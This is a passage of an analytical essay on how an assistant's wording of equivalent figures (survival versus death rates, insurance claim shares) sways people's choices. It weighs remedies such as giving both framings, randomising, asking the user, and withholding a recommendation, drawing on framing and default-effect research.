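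In two experiments, people who saw both framings tended to respond like those who saw only the positive one, rather than falling halfway between the two groups. In the study of simulated medical decisions described earlier, people who saw both figures favoured surgery, as did those who saw only survival figures. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a trial with a similar pattern, in which people who read only negative wording found a more toxic but more effective treatment less desirable than people who read positive or mixed wording did.

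Another experiment went the other way. According to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, people were more willing to join a trial when they read about its benefits as losses they could avoid, and those who read about both gains and losses responded much like the loss group. (Many of the statements in that experiment were vague, so it is unclear what participants understood.)

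A researcher could treat the choices people make after seeing both figures as the baseline. Negative wording would then count as the distortion in the two treatment studies, and gain wording would in the study of trial participation. This convention is reasonable because people have at least seen both considerations. But one figure may sway people so much more than the other that showing both has the same effect as a one-sided message.

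Giving both figures also makes messages longer. An answer with five probabilities would need ten, and the extra ones can obscure the comparison that matters. In a 2010 experiment by Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, people who saw diagrams showing only cancer survival were less likely to prefer adding chemotherapy to hormone treatment than people whose diagrams also showed deaths and their causes. The causes of death were extra information, so the experiment did not test framing alone. PIF also cites the same team's conclusion that leaving redundant mortality figures out of diagrams may be preferable, which is in tension with the advice to give both.

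### Drawing the wording at random

An assistant could also choose the wording at random. This stops the shop's commission from influencing the choice and spreads the effects of each wording evenly over customers. It doesn't help the individual customer, though, because she still hears only one wording, which may determine what she buys. Two customers with the same needs could buy different policies because they heard different wordings.

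Randomising the wording doesn't reveal what people want either. In *What I say depends on how you ask*, Bloem and Rahman (2024) surveyed 3,931 people in Bangladesh about mobile banking. They asked some people whether they agreed that it was trustworthy, and others whether they agreed that it was not. Across six pairs of statements, the wording changed the share who expressed a favourable view by 7 to 21 percentage points. Bloem and Rahman recommend randomising the wording and reporting the two results as bounds on the true value. But the true value may lie outside those bounds if both wordings push people the same way.

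Averaging the two results can even change a decision. Suppose that 60% of voters would vote the same way under either wording of a referendum question, and that 70% of these support the proposal. The other 40% say yes to one wording and no to the other. If half the voters see each wording, support is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

Goldin and Reck point out that mixing two wordings evenly pulls the result towards 50%. A proposal that needs two-thirds of the vote can then fail even though 70% of the voters unaffected by the wording support it. They suggest that counting only those voters may be the best option in such cases.

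Even when the assistant picks a wording at random, whoever writes the list of wordings can also influence the result. In the lung cancer experiment, 18% of people chose radiation after reading survival figures and 44% did after reading mortality figures, so choosing between the two wordings by coin toss would lead 31% to choose radiation. If someone added another survival wording with the same effect as the first, choosing evenly among the three would lower that to about 27%.

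### Asking the user

Asking the patient whether she wants to hear survival rates or death rates can itself influence her, because the question mentions death. Asking may still seem fairer, since it gives her some control over what influences her, and if she picks the death rate, nobody can accuse the assistant of imposing it.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a set of options together with an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect the choice but shouldn't count when someone else judges what is best for the person. Defaults, order and exposure to an anchor are examples. In the paper's terms, a person who can choose among several situations is in a new one, with its own ancillary condition. Letting the patient pick her frame therefore moves the problem back a step. She may also pick the more comforting figure because it is comforting,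 which helps her feel better but doesn't necessarily help her decide.

The assistant could instead ask her to restate her choice and her reasons in her own words before acting on it. This resembles an established practice in medicine. The international standards for patient decision aids recommend exercises that help patients work out how desirable each option is to them, according to *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* (van Til, Peay and Osman, 2026). Restating a choice may also weaken the framing effect, as justifying a choice in writing did in Takemura's experiment.

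A restatement is less useful if the patient only repeats what she has just heard, such as "I want it because 80% survive." The assistant could then ask a more precise question, such as how low the survival rate would have to be for her to refuse. If she says 70%, a treatment with 80% survival is acceptable. But if asked how high the death rate would have to be, she might say 15%, which rules out the same treatment because its death rate is 20%. Her answers would show the conflict but not resolve it. This questioning also takes time and effort, so it suits a decision about an operation better than one about a phone policy.

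### Withholding a recommendation

If a live check shows that a customer's decision flips with the wording, the assistant could decline to recommend either policy. It would explain the facts, tell her that her answer seems to depend on how it describes them, and leave the choice to her. This at least stops it from treating a choice that its own wording produced as proof of what she wants.

Declining to make a recommendation also has effects. If someone choosing insurance then does nothing, she gets the default, which might be no coverage. A patient who can't choose between two treatments may especially need advice, and a doctor who stopped advising whenever patients wavered would be little help to them. Also, the more wordings the assistant tries, the more decisions will flip under at least one of them, so a very thorough assistant that declined in every such case would recommend almost nothing.

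### What consistent choices reveal

Economists face the same problem when they try to infer what people want from what they choose. Bernheim and Rangel propose following people's choices where those choices agree and accepting ambiguity where they don't. By their definition, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

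Suppose a customer ranks three policies A, B, C under one wording and B, A, C under another. She never takes C when she could have A or B, so both are better for her than C by this standard. The standard does not rank A against B, but the assistant can still advise against C without deciding which wording to trust. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation has no cycles under weak assumptions. They also prove that no other ranking separates more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made.

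The weakness is that adding more conditions can only remove comparisons. Bernheim and Rangel accept that if analysts counted every conceivable situation, people's choices might be almost useless as a guide. They therefore let analysts discard some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person. But an evaluator can't use this to identify manipulative wordings, because she would have to identify them before she could discard them.

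She won't find that out from the choices alone. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who makes one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation, while others would trust the later one on the grounds that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. People disagree in a similar way about whether the death rate sobers a patient or merely frightens her.

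Goldin and Reck try to infer employees' preferences using data from a large American firm that switched its pension plan for new employees from opt-in to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. If a default can only make people more likely to choose it, the 49.1% who opted in would have enrolled under either default, and the 14.1% who opted out would have stayed out under either. So 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either default, and 49.1 / 63.2 = 77.7% of these prefer to enrol.

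The other 36.8% take whichever option is the default, and their choices contain no information about what they prefer. All of them might want a pension, or none. What Goldin and Reck can say about them depends entirely on what they assume:

| Assumption | Switchers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The default may push people either way | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
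| The default only pulls people towards itself | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also, switchers want the same as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Also, this holds only among employees of similar age, sex, race and pay | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Instead, people ignore the default when they have enough at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The consistent employees' 77.7% probably doesn't apply to everyone. Goldin and Reck found that groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who wanted to enrol, so consistent employees probably differ from the rest. People are more likely to fill in the form when they have a lot to gain from a pension.

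The same reasoning applies to the insurance figures. If "pays 90%" can only make policy A more attractive, 50% of customers choose A under either wording and 42% never do. The remaining 8% choose A only when they read "pays 90%", so the share of all customers who prefer A is anywhere from 50% to 58%.

### Two readings of a persistent flip

Some decisions keep flipping after the person has seen both wordings, understood that they are equivalent and had time to think. One reading is that she has no settled preference. Goldin and Reck mention this as a philosophical starting point on which the analysis of the pension data ends with the 77.7%, because the other employees have no preferences that ought to count. (Bermúdez would add that she might have quasi-cyclical preferences, which differ by description.)

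On this reading, neither policy goes against what the customer wants, though she can still object that the shop's commission determined which one she bought. The consequences may also be serious even if she has no preference between them, as with surgery and radiation. And a seller has an obvious motive to claim that his customers don't know what they want.

Slightly improving one option can help narrow down what a flip means. If a customer is exactly indifferent between policies A and B, a $5 discount on A should lead her to choose it under either wording. If her choice still flips with the wording, she isn't exactly indifferent. She may find the policies too different to compare, or she may have a preference that the wording overrides, and the discount can't show which.

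The other reading is that she has a preference but her choices don't reveal it. The assistant then has to justify its wording on other grounds, such as how well people understand it or how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that 30% of people keep whatever organ donation default they get, and that 80% of these would want to donate if they thought about it. An opt-in system misses willing donors who make up 24% of the population, and an opt-out system registers the 6% who would object. The opt-out system does less harm if wrongly registering someone is less than four times as bad as missing a willing donor.

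The 80% in this calculation can't come from these people's choices, since they keep any default. It would have to come from something like a survey, and Bloem and Rahman's results show how much a survey's wording can matter. Even a rough estimate may be enough when one mistake is much worse than the other. If hearing the death rate makes patients wait a week and waiting is harmless, an assistant has a reason to give the death rate. If the illness is urgent, it would have a reason to give the survival rate instead.

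An assistant can also justify its wording by showing that it would have used the same words if the operator's interests had been reversed. An evaluator can test this without a baseline by telling the assistant that policy B now earns the commission and checking whether its descriptions of the two policies change. An assistant that passes this test can still favour the operator. If it always quotes the share of claims that insurers pay, it treats A and B alike but makes buying either policy look better than going without insurance.
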